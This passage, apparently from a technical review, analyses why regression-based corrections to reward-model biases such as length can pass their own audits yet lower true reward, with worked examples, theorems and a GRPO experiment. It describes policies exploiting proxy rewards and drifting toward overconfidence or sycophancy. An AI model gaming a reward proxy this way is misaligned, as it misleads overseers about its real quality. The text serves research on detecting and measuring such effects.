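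The proof does not depend on the true reward. If a developer mistakenly chose to remove factual accuracy, its coefficient would also fall to zero. Measuring the coefficient again on the audit distribution therefore checks only the arithmetic. If a developer fits the correction on half of the audit set and measures it on the other half, the coefficient will differ slightly from zero, but the difference is sampling error and shrinks as the set grows. The check is more useful for a penalty whose size someone chose by hand, because it shows whether the penalty was about right for the audited responses.

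After a projection correction, the score can still correlate with length even though its length coefficient is zero. If longer responses are also more accurate and the proxy rewards accuracy, they will still tend to score higher. Some methods remove the whole correlation. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) regresses the score on length alone. For each response, it fits a line to the scores of the responses closest in length, giving more weight to the closest ones, and uses the line to predict the score from length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Subtracting the predicted score leaves almost no relation between length and reward on the set used for fitting, so a correlation check on that set is nearly as uninformative as the coefficient check. The subtraction also removes any reward that longer responses received for being better.

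### The coefficient depends on where the responses lie

The slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on which part of the curve the data cover. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, state the proposition that, for a given average relation between inputs and output, the regression coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the relation is non-linear. The coefficient on length therefore reflects both the proxy and the audit distribution, so it can be zero on the audit set and non-zero on the responses that the trained policy writes.

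Reward model scores appear to vary nonlinearly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that scores rise steeply with length among short responses, level off among longer ones, and in some cases fall slightly at the end. Suppose, as a simplification, that the proxy adds one point per hundred tokens up to 300 tokens and nothing after that. An audit set of responses under 300 tokens gives a coefficient of 1, and the correction completely removes the length bonus on that set. Above 300 tokens, however, it deducts a point per hundred tokens that the proxy never added. A policy that writes 400 to 800 tokens therefore faces a net coefficient of −1, which discourages useful detail. If the audit set contains only responses over 300 tokens, the fitted coefficient is zero. The correction then does nothing, and a policy that writes short answers can still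 gain by padding them.

A good fit on the audit set doesn't show that the linear model is right, because a curve can look straight over a narrow range, as Buja and colleagues point out. In this example, the line fits the short responses perfectly. Their sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines a regression as misspecified if its result changes with the distribution of the inputs. This suggests an easy test, which is to estimate the coefficient separately on short and long responses, or on two datasets, and compare the estimates. A difference larger than sampling error shows that the linear model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the policy may produce responses outside the range of both sets.

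Fitting a curve instead of a line accounts for the nonlinear effect of length, but only over the lengths in the audit set. It does not account for interactions between features. If the proxy rewards length mainly when a response also sounds confident, the average reward for length depends on how many confident responses the audit set includes.

### Linear proxies: the coefficient stays at zero but the averages move

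If the proxy is exactly a weighted sum of the features, its coefficients are the same on every distribution, so a coefficient corrected to zero stays zero as the policy changes. True reward can still fall because the features are correlated.

Lamparth and colleagues analyse a reference policy whose features follow a joint bell curve with means of zero, variances of one and correlation matrix $\Sigma$. As with a single feature, optimising a linear reward only shifts the curve: with coefficients $c$, its mean moves to $\Sigma c/\beta$. If the targeted feature is number 1 and its coefficient was $a$, the correction changes the average of feature $j$ by

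$$-\frac{\Sigma_{j1}\,a}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the three features are length, confidence and quality, and the true reward is quality alone. The proxy adds all three with a coefficient of 1, and $\beta = 1$. Longer responses from the reference policy sound less confident (a correlation of −0.5), because hedging adds words, and are somewhat better (0.3). Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

| | Original proxy | After the length correction |
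|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on length, on any distribution | 1 | 0 |
| Coefficient on confidence, on any distribution | 1 | 1 |
| Policy's average length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Policy's average confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Policy's average quality (true reward) | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Average confidence doubles although the proxy's weight on confidence is unchanged. The weight on length had kept confidence lower, because longer responses contain more hedging, and the correction removed that weight. Lamparth and colleagues describe such outcomes as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. That description is slightly misleading for a linear proxy, since the pressure on confidence has not grown. True reward falls by 0.3 because the weight on length had also favoured better responses.

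The pressure on other features can grow when the training algorithm rescales rewards, as GRPO does. With three uncorrelated features and coefficients of 2, 1 and 1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 2.4, and removing the first feature lowers it to about 1.4. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a given difference in confidence counts about 1.7 times as much as it did before the removal. Lamparth and colleagues note that PPO implementations that standardise rewards change the effective KL coefficient in the same way. Correlated features can reverse the effect. In one of their examples, the correction raises the mean squared score from 1.25 to 2.00, so dividing by the standard deviation would weaken the pressure on the remaining features.

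### One proxy, two audits and opposite corrections

To show how much the choice of audit set can matter, Lamparth and colleagues add a squared term to the proxy:

$$R = \phi_3, \qquad \tilde R = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3 + \phi_1^2.$$

The targeted feature $\phi_1$ could again be length, now measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Its correlation in the reference policy is 0.3 with the off-target feature $\phi_2$ and 0.2 with quality, $\phi_3$. The KL coefficient is 4. Because of the squared term, one more unit of length is worth about $1 + 2\phi_1$ points, which is positive for most responses but negative for those more than half a standard deviation shorter than average.

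The audit distributions have the same variances and correlations as the reference policy and differ only in their average length, $m$. The paper's regression has no constant term, and its coefficient on length is

$$g_1 = 1 + 2m + \frac{(m - m^3)\,s}{1 + m^2 s}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 - 0.3^2 - 0.2^2} \approx 1.15.$$

An audit mean of 0 gives a coefficient of 1.000. An audit mean of −1.5 gives −1.399, because in a set of unusually short responses the proxy mostly gives lower scores to the longer ones. Subtracting this negative dependence adds 1.399 points per unit of length. The table compares the two corrections, using policy averages derived from the paper's formulas.

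| | No correction | Fitted at audit mean 0 | Fitted at audit mean −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on length before correction, on that audit | – | 1.000 | −1.399 |
| Coefficient after correction, on the same audit | – | 0 | 0 |
| Points per unit in the reward's linear length term | 1 | 0 | 2.399 |
| Policy's average length | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| Policy's average off-target feature | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
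| Policy's average true reward | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.515 |

Each correction passes its own audit perfectly, but the first lowers true reward by 0.100 and the second raises it by 0.140. Lamparth and colleagues confirmed these changes by fitting the proxy to 100,000 simulated preferences 50 times, which gave average changes of −0.0997 and +0.1401. The proxy in this example reproduces the simulated annotators' preferences almost exactly, so a better-trained reward model would not have avoided the problem.

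The second correction increases the reward for length, the feature it was supposed to neutralise, and the policy's responses become longer. True reward rises only because longer responses are slightly better in this reference policy. If the correlation between length and quality were −0.2 instead of +0.2, the two changes in true reward would swap signs. A developer who measured only true reward would correctly conclude that the second correction transfers, but might also wrongly conclude that it had removed the length bias.

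The first correction does reduce the payment for length, but the coefficient comes back after training. The policy's responses are now a quarter of a standard deviation longer than the reference policy's, and on them a regression with a constant term gives the corrected reward a coefficient of 0.5 on length. (At an audit mean of 0, including the constant makes no difference to the correction.)

Testing each correction on the other's audit set would reveal the problem. The first correction has a coefficient of −2.399 on the second audit distribution, and the second has a coefficient of +2.399 on the first. The developer still could not tell from this test which correction to use, since neither audit set consists of the policy's own responses.

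The missing constant term does not cause the reversal, because including one would make the coefficient $1 + 2m$, or −2 at the second audit mean, which is even further from 1. The strength of the curve matters much more. If the squared term were a tenth as large, the second audit would give a coefficient of 0.76, and the correction would be about a quarter too small instead of in the wrong direction. A complete reversal therefore requires a strongly curved proxy or a very unrepresentative audit set, but much milder versions of either are enough to make the correction the wrong size.

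Lamparth and colleagues call a correction *audit-distribution sensitive* if changing only the audit distribution used to fit it changes the kind of outcome that training produces. They advise developers to fit the correction on at least two audit sets from different sources, such as human comparisons and language-model comparisons, and to train a policy with each version. Even two sets of human comparisons can differ considerably. They cite a result in which a rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant human labels in PRISM, a preference dataset, but only 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models.

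### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

An audit can also mislead when it pools responses to different prompts. Suppose it contains two answers to a factual question and two responses to an essay request.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Original score | Score after pooled correction | Score after within-prompt correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 100 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Question | 300 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
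| Essay | 300 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Essay | 500 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

A regression line through all four original scores rises by one point per hundred tokens. Subtracting this trend from each score gives the fourth column, where the correlation between length and score is exactly zero. Yet for each prompt, the longer answer still scores two points more than the shorter one. Picking the higher-scoring answer to each prompt therefore selects the longer one both times, as with the original proxy.

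The pooled slope mixes two relations. Among answers to the same prompt, the original score rises by 2 points per hundred tokens. Between prompts it does not rise with length, because both pairs average 8 points even though the essays are 200 tokens longer. The two relations have equal weight in this example, so the pooled slope is 1 point per hundred tokens. Optimisation responds only to the relation within a prompt. Best-of-N chooses among answers to one prompt, GRPO compares each answer with others in its group, and the exponential formula gives the same policy if every score for a prompt is increased by the same amount.

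Part of the pooled slope is also arbitrary, because human comparisons do not determine prompt-wide shifts. A reward model that gave both essays two more points would fit the comparisons equally well, but its pooled slope would be 1.5 instead of 1, and the pooled correction would be 50% larger.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's average from the features and the scores before running the regression. Here that gives a slope of 2. In the corrected scores, shown in the last column, length no longer affects the choice between answers to the same prompt. This correction would fail a pooled audit, because across all four answers the corrected score falls by one point per hundred tokens.

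The pooled method can also err in the other direction, by penalising length where there was no bias. This happens when harder prompts receive longer answers and higher scores, but length makes no difference within a prompt. The problem also occurs in real reward models, where Lamparth and colleagues measured substantial within-prompt correlations after a correction had almost eliminated the pooled one. Centring by prompt removes this error, but the lemma applies to the centred regression too, so that correction also passes its own audit automatically.

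## Theory: why no score from the audit distribution can certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from stored responses can, in general, catch what a check of regression coefficients misses. This includes ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations with human labels, and it holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited response.

The proof compares two hypothetical starting models. One pads its longer answers, and the other writes at length only when it has more to say. Removing the reward for length helps the first model and harms the second. The audit set consists of stored responses that neither model wrote, so every score computed from it is the same in both cases.

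### Classifying what a correction does

Fix a reference policy and a KL coefficient. Let $\pi$ be the optimal policy for the original proxy and $\pi'$ the optimal policy for the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by the change in true reward and by the *drift* in each off-target feature $\phi_j$:

$$\Delta J = J(\pi', R) - J(\pi, R), \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j].$$

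| | No off-target feature drifts | At least one off-target feature drifts |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| True reward stays the same | Silent non-op | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| True reward falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

A correction transfers if it falls in the top row. The paper counts a feature as off-target only if, over the audit distribution, the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. A feature with some real value, as length often has, is therefore not off-target, and drift towards it does not count as substitution.

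With real data no average stays exactly constant, so Lamparth and colleagues also define a version with tolerances, by default a multiple of each estimate's standard error. Tracking more features then makes it harder to get a result with no apparent drift. If none of ten off-target features has moved and their errors are independent, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have drifted at the usual 5% level. The definition also compares only averages, so a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and underconfident on the rest could show no drift in confidence.

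The classification also ignores what happens to the targeted feature after training. In the earlier example with a squared length term, the correction fitted to unusually short responses ended up rewarding length more. If length and the off-target feature had been uncorrelated in that reference policy, true reward would rise by 0.14 and the off-target feature would not change. The correction would then count as a "successful mitigation", even though it lengthens the average response by 0.71 standard deviations. Anyone using these categories should also report how far the targeted feature drifts.

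### Four reference policies with one audit result

The proof uses three features, which we can think of as length ($\phi_1$), confidence ($\phi_2$) and quality ($\phi_3$). The true reward is quality alone, and the proxy adds all three:

$$R = \phi_3, \qquad \tilde R = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3.$$

In the audit distribution, the features are independent standard normal variables. A regression on this distribution gives each feature a coefficient of 1, so the projection correction for length subtracts $\phi_1$ and leaves $\tilde R' = \phi_2 + \phi_3$.

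There are four reference policies. In each, the features again have mean zero and variance one, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence ($\Sigma_{12}$) and with quality ($\Sigma_{13}$). As before, optimising a linear reward with coefficients $c$ moves the average features to $\Sigma c/\beta$. The coefficients are $(1,1,1)$ for the original proxy and $(0,1,1)$ for the corrected one. Average confidence therefore goes from $(1+\Sigma_{12})/\beta$ to $1/\beta$, and average quality from $(1+\Sigma_{13})/\beta$ to $1/\beta$, which gives

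$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}.$$

The table sets $\beta = 1$ and the length–quality correlation of policy C to $\delta = 1/4$. In the paper, $\delta$ can be any small positive number below one half.

| Reference policy | $\Sigma_{12}$ | $\Sigma_{13}$ | Average confidence, before → after | True reward, before → after | Drift in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
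|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit distribution, the features, the true reward, the proxy and the correction are the same in all four rows, so any score that depends only on these is also the same. This proves the theorem (Theorem 3.9 in the paper). The correlations are possible because $1 - \Sigma_{12}^2 - \Sigma_{13}^2$, which must be positive, is at least 0.5 in every row. The paper's general assumptions also require bounded rewards, so the proof truncates each reference policy to a large box. The two zeros in the drift column remain exactly zero because confidence is independent of the other features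 in policies A and D. The other changes keep their signs if the box is large enough.

The theorem covers every score that depends only on the joint distribution of the proxy, the corrected proxy, the true reward and the features over the audited responses. Examples include ranking accuracy (with or without controls for style), correlation with the true reward, and measures of distance between reward functions. Adding a set of flattering answers to a benchmark, or more candidates per prompt, changes the audit distribution, but the theorem still covers the resulting score. It does not cover evaluations in which the trained policy writes new responses, such as AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a policy's answers with those of a baseline.

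The last two steps in the table also show why looking only at the corrected policy would not help. After the correction, average confidence and true reward are both 1 in every row. Average length also falls by exactly 1 in every row, so a developer who checked that responses had become shorter would see the same success in all four. The outcomes differ because, before the correction, the reward for length was lowering quality in policies A and B and raising it in C and D.

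### How much the theorem shows

A more general formula identifies what the audit lacks. Suppose a correction subtracts $a\phi_1$ from any proxy, linear or not. Let $\pi_t$ be the optimal policy when the correction subtracts only a fraction $t$ of that amount, so that $\pi_0$ is the original optimum and $\pi_1$ the corrected one. Differentiating the exponential formula with respect to $t$ and adding up the changes gives

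$$\Delta J = -\frac{a}{\beta}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(\phi_1, R \mid x)\big]\,dt.$$

When $a$ is positive, the correction helps if longer answers to the same prompt tend to be worse, averaged over the policies between the two optima. An audit can measure this relation only over its own responses. If the relation is similar under those policies, the audit will predict the direction of the change correctly.

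The theorem proves that the relation can differ, but not how often it does, so audits may still be informative. If longer answers relate to quality in much the same way for most starting models, audit scores could be right nearly every time, although the theorem rules out a guarantee that they are.

The argument also works by varying the reference policy, which the benchmark does not measure. The outcome depends on that policy, so it is unsurprising that a score that ignores it cannot determine the outcome. Letting the auditor know the true reward helps less than it seems to, because the auditor knows it only for the audited responses. A developer who has the reference policy can get the missing information by sampling from it. With 1,000 responses and their true rewards, the developer can estimate the correlation between length and quality to within about 0.06, which easily distinguishes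 −0.5 from 0.25.

A version of the result also holds when the reference policy stays the same. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 responses, and consider two candidates for the true reward. The first equals quality everywhere, while the second equals quality on the audited responses and minus quality on all others. Every audit score is the same under both. But a policy hardly ever reproduces an audited response word for word, so a correction that raises true reward under one candidate lowers it by almost the same amount under the other. This argument is weaker than the four-policy construction, because nobody believes the second candidate is the true reward, and any assumption that similar responses have similar true reward rules it out. The four-policy construction uses only simple sums as rewards and bell curves as policies. Unlike the proofs by Fluri and colleagues, it does not rely on a large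 error among rare responses.

The word "substitution" needs more scrutiny than the proof because it suggests that the off-target feature should increase. In policies B and C, confidence instead falls by 0.5. These cases count as redirection only because the definition includes drift in either direction.

Changing the correlation between length and confidence in policies B and C from 0.5 to −0.5 fixes this. The correlations are still possible, because the condition for that involves only their squares, and the changes in true reward stay the same, because they depend only on $\Sigma_{13}$. The theorem still holds, but the correction now raises average off-target confidence from 0.5 to 1.

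Even with the repair, true reward falls in policy C for the same reason as in policy D. Longer answers were slightly better, and the correction removed the incentive to write them. Confidence has no weight in the true reward, so its drift does not lower it. This follows from the definition, at least over the audited responses, because a feature that affected true reward by itself would not count as off-target. In this construction, "bias substitution" and "overcorrection" therefore describe the same loss and differ only in whether some other feature moved at the same time.

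### When reweighting an audit can work

The construction requires the audit responses to come from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If the two distributions are the same and the developer knows $\beta$, Lamparth and colleagues point out that the audit responses can stand in for the optimised policy's, given suitable weights. For $n$ reference responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt, the exponential formula gives the estimate

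$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R \mid x] \approx \frac{\sum_{k} e^{\tilde R'(x,y_k)/\beta}\, R(x,y_k)}{\sum_{k} e^{\tilde R'(x,y_k)/\beta}}.$$

Averaging over prompts estimates $J(\pi', R)$. Using the original proxy in the weights estimates $J(\pi, R)$, and replacing $R$ with a feature estimates that feature's drift. These estimates require true-reward labels for the audited responses, but no training.

With a single prompt, as in the construction, this estimate is one of the scores that the theorem covers. This does not contradict the theorem, because the estimate is correct only when the audit responses come from the reference policy. Applied to the theorem's audit set, where length is uncorrelated with everything else, the estimate would wrongly predict no change in true reward for each of the four policies.

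This technique is called *importance sampling*. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that it needs about $e^{L}$ samples, where $L$ is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplied the samples. The threshold is approximate, with a margin that grows with the spread of the log weights. Since the estimate above treats each prompt separately, $e^L$ is the number of responses needed *per prompt*.

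For the uncorrected optimum of policy C, $L$ equals $2.25/\beta^2$. Reweighting then needs about ten responses per prompt at $\beta = 1$, which is practical, but about 8,000 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about $4 \times 10^{15}$ at $\beta = 0.25$. It can therefore replace a mild optimisation run, but the number of responses it needs becomes impossible well before the optimisation becomes extreme.

A sample that is too small also shows no sign of the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider a sample smaller than the threshold by a factor of $e^{t}$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t/2}$, the estimated share of responses with weight below $e^{L-t/2}$ in the target distribution is 100%, however small their actual share. For $t = 10$, that probability is over 99%. This happens because the sample almost certainly contains no responses with larger weights, and dividing by the total weight makes the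 estimated shares of the sampled responses add up to 100%.

For the flaw that occurs once in a million responses, an optimised policy that writes flawed answers 99.8% of the time has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, so reweighting needs about a million responses to a prompt. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss the flaw, and the estimated share of flawed answers will then be zero. The estimated variance will also be zero, because all the other answers have the same proxy score and hence the same weight. People often use this variance to judge whether such an estimate has settled, but Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against relying on it.

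A small KL divergence does not make reweighting safe either. When the optimised policy writes flawed answers 2.2% of the time, its divergence from the reference policy is only 0.19 nats, and the general threshold for the sample size is barely more than one response. A sample that small can give a rough average of a quantity that varies little, but it is too small to find the flaw. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate result for rare events, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates with its bounds above and below the threshold. This result replaces the target distribution with the same distribution conditioned on the event. Here the conditioned distribution contains only flawed answers. Its divergence from the reference policy is again 13.8 nats, so the required sample is about a million responses.

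In principle, a developer could also reweight responses from another model by including in each weight the ratio of the response's probability under the reference policy to its probability under the model that generated it. But even a difference of 0.1 nats per token between the two models adds up to 20 nats over a 200-token answer, which requires nearly 500 million responses per prompt.

### Rankings ignore the scale of the reward

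Many benchmarks report only whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. Such a score is also unaffected by the scale of the reward, even when the audit responses come from the reference policy. But the scale affects the optimised policy in the same way as $\beta$ does, so halving the scale has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

The table below shows how much this can matter for the four reference policies. It compares three versions of the same corrected proxy at $\beta = 1$, and each cell gives the drift in confidence, then the change in true reward. The last version is the corrected proxy multiplied by 1.22, which restores the original root-mean-square score on the audit set.

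| Reference policy | As fitted | At half the scale | At the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, +0.5 | −0.5, 0 | +0.22, +0.72 |
| B | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, 0 | −0.28, +0.72 |
| C | −0.5, −0.25 | −1, −0.75 | −0.28, −0.03 |
| D | 0, −0.5 | −0.5, −1 | +0.22, −0.28 |

All three versions rank every pair of responses identically. At half the scale, the gains for policies A and B disappear. At the original scale, the loss for policy C nearly disappears, while confidence rises for policies A and D. Under the exact definitions, policy A therefore changes from successful mitigation to contaminated success, and policy D changes from overcorrection to bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues recommend restoring the scale by default, to separate the effect of scale from the effect of removing a feature, and acknowledge that the choice can change the classification. In this example, rescaling causes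 the rise in confidence because it enlarges the remaining terms.

This problem is easier to solve than that of not knowing the reference policy. An auditor can detect a change of scale by reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, as Lamparth and colleagues advise. A uniform change of scale also does not affect GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation within each group, or best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. A best-of-N test therefore cannot reveal a change of scale that would affect a PPO run with unstandardised rewards.

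Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, reach a similar conclusion about rankings by studying the speed of training instead of its end point. They measure how much a reward model's scores vary among the responses the current policy is likely to write to a prompt. When this variance is low, the training signal is weak. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average initial variance. Cutting that variance 1,000-fold therefore raises the lower bound on training time tenfold.

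Ranking accuracy does not measure this variance. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model with perfect accuracy can raise true reward arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can do this by scoring one excellent response clearly above all the others. With $M$ possible responses, that alone ranks a fraction $2/M$ of the pairs correctly, which is the accuracy in their theorem.

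They also prove that the same reward model can separate one policy's likely responses well and another's hardly at all, so the best reward model depends on the starting policy. This independently supports Lamparth's view of the reference policy. It also means that scores normalised on an audit set may still be nearly equal on the responses the policy writes. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps, and the comparisons between reward models also assume that every response has its own adjustable parameter. But experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the predictions.

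A developer testing a correction should therefore be wary of a short training run that changes little. If the correction removed most of the variation in reward among the starting policy's responses, the policy may not have moved far enough to show a gain or a loss.

### Measuring the optimised policies instead

Besides their negative result, Lamparth and colleagues prove that a score can always identify the outcome if it also has access to the proxy, the corrected proxy, the true reward and the features on the responses of both optimised policies, along with a list of which features are off-target (Theorem 3.10). To prove this, they compute $\Delta J$ and each $\Delta_j$ from those responses and look up the outcome in the classification. The answer is unique because the categories do not overlap. A corollary extends the result to the silent non-op.

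Nearly all of this follows from the definitions. The paper defines the outcomes by $\Delta J$ and $\Delta_j$, so anyone who knows those numbers knows the outcome. The only mathematical step is to check that the averages are finite. Lamparth and colleagues do not claim that their list of inputs is the shortest possible, and they note that any information that determines the same numbers would work.

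The proof does not depend on how the two policies arose, so the result holds for policies from an actual training run as well as for theoretical optima. It also holds for *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The negative theorem carries over to that method only partly. A policy trained this way has an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the theorem applies to corrections that edit this reward after training, for scores that ignore prompt-wide shifts. Most length corrections for direct preference optimisation change the training loss instead. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same limitation there but do not prove it.

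Sampling from the trained policies avoids the exponential growth in sample size that reweighting requires. If true reward has a standard deviation of one point under each policy, a developer needs about 250 labelled responses from each of the two optimised policies to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss of 0.25 points in policy C. This number does not depend on how far the policies have moved from the reference policy. Detecting a change of 0.02 points with the same probability would take about 39,000 responses from each.

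The theorem assumes that someone can measure the true reward of those responses, which is a hard condition to meet. In practice a developer must use human raters, a test with known answers or a judge model, each of which is another proxy. Such a proxy can still be useful because the policy was not optimised against it, so training did not specifically favour responses that exploit its mistakes. That advantage disappears for mistakes that the proxy shares with the reward model. If both score confident responses as if they were accurate, the policy can become more confident and less accurate while the measured $\Delta J$ rises.

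This is also the best reason to measure off-target features. A developer who knew the exact change in true reward, $\Delta J$, could tell from its sign whether a correction transfers, without measuring those features. With an imperfect judge, a sharp rise in confidence or flattery is a reason to doubt a measured improvement and to read the responses. This check works only for features that somebody thought to measure.

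## Experiments: optimising against a corrected reward

The proofs show that a correction can pass an audit and then cause harm. Measuring the size of that harm with real reward models requires optimising a policy against a corrected reward.

The usual design for such experiments comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score follows a curve of the form $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, so it peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. The coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy, which makes the height of the peak predictable. More data raises the peak only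 slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. The logarithm fitted almost as well, so each tenfold increase in data gave about the same gain as the last, or slightly less.

In that work the proxy stays fixed, and the question is how hard to optimise it. A failed correction changes the proxy and, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, can do harm even under moderate optimisation. To show such harm, an experiment needs matching runs on the corrected and original rewards, because a fall in true reward during the corrected run might also have happened with the original reward.

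### A length penalty in GRPO training

Lamparth and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They trained it with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading public reward model, minus $\lambda$ points per hundred tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

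Each run lasted 600 updates at $\beta = 0.02$, with groups of four responses and a cap of 256 tokens per response. Each update appears to have used one prompt, which would make about 2,400 sampled responses per run, a very small amount of training.

The team then tested the policies on other tasks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. TriviaQA asks open-ended factual questions. For each one, the policy gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and accuracy, calculated over ten ranges of stated probability. Discrimination (AUROC) is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated probability than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means the stated probabilities rank correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance. To measure sycophancy, the team had a simulated user question the policy's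 answers and counted how often the policy abandoned a correct one. Brackets in the table show 95% intervals.

| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
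| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 [0.23, 0.28] | 0.30 [0.26, 0.34] | 0.41 [0.32, 0.50] |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 [0.52, 0.64] | 0.65 [0.59, 0.70] | 0.60 [0.54, 0.66] |

The penalty shortened responses as intended without changing MMLU accuracy. But at $\lambda = 8$, the policy's accuracy on the open-ended questions was 15 percentage points lower, and its stated confidence predicted its correctness less well. Training without the penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty is responsible, not RLHF in general.

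The size of the loss is much less certain than its existence. With 1,000 sampled questions, a single run's accuracy has a sampling error of only about ±0.03, so most of the interval's width at $\lambda = 8$ must come from differences between the four runs. An interval estimated from just four runs also tends to be too narrow. At $\lambda = 4$, only length differs clearly from the runs without a penalty.

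### Did the pressure move to confidence?

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at $\lambda = 8$ as harmful bias substitution because true reward (measured by TriviaQA accuracy) fell while confidence, an off-target feature, rose. They suggest that hedging takes up words and lowers reward model scores, so a policy trained to be brief drops its hedges and sounds more confident than it should.

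There is good evidence that this reward model scores hedged answers lower. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers on four sets of questions. The Skywork model then scored the correct answer above a wrong one 27 percentage points less often. But stated confidence did not rise in the runs without a length penalty, which used the same reward model, so this bias against hedging cannot explain the change by itself.

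The increase in overconfidence also comes mostly from lower accuracy. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, average confidence rose by 0.04 and accuracy fell by 0.15, which widened the gap between them from 0.24 to 0.43. The fall in accuracy therefore accounts for about four fifths of the increase. A policy that had become worse at the questions without adjusting its stated probabilities would show much the same pattern.

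The penalty also probably did not increase the pressure on features other than length. GRPO's rescaling strengthens that pressure only if the correction lowers the variance of the scores. This variance falls as the penalty grows, until the penalty cancels the reward's dependence on length. It then rises, returning to its original level at twice that penalty. Average length rose by 12 tokens at $\lambda = 0$ and fell by 4 at $\lambda = 4$, which suggests that a penalty of about 3 would have cancelled the dependence. By this rough estimate, the variance returned to its original level at a penalty of about 6, so at $\lambda = 8$ it was above that level and the rescaling slightly weakened the pressure on confidence.

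A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too strong. At $\lambda = 8$ the policy's responses were 22 tokens shorter than before any training, so the corrected reward favoured short responses. Anything that tends to accompany short answers, including a confident tone, would then become more common. At $\lambda = 4$, where length stayed near its original level, there was no clear harm. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the small number of runs, and the estimates lean towards harm, so four more seeds at $\lambda = 4$ would be informative.

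Training on the length penalty alone, with no reward model, would better separate the explanations. If accuracy fell just as far, pressure for brevity would be enough to explain the loss. If accuracy fell only when the reward model was present, that would support the idea that the policy was optimising for the reward model's other preferences. Lamparth and colleagues propose checking instead whether the reward model gives higher scores for stated confidence in the policy's own responses when length is held fixed, but they have not yet done so.

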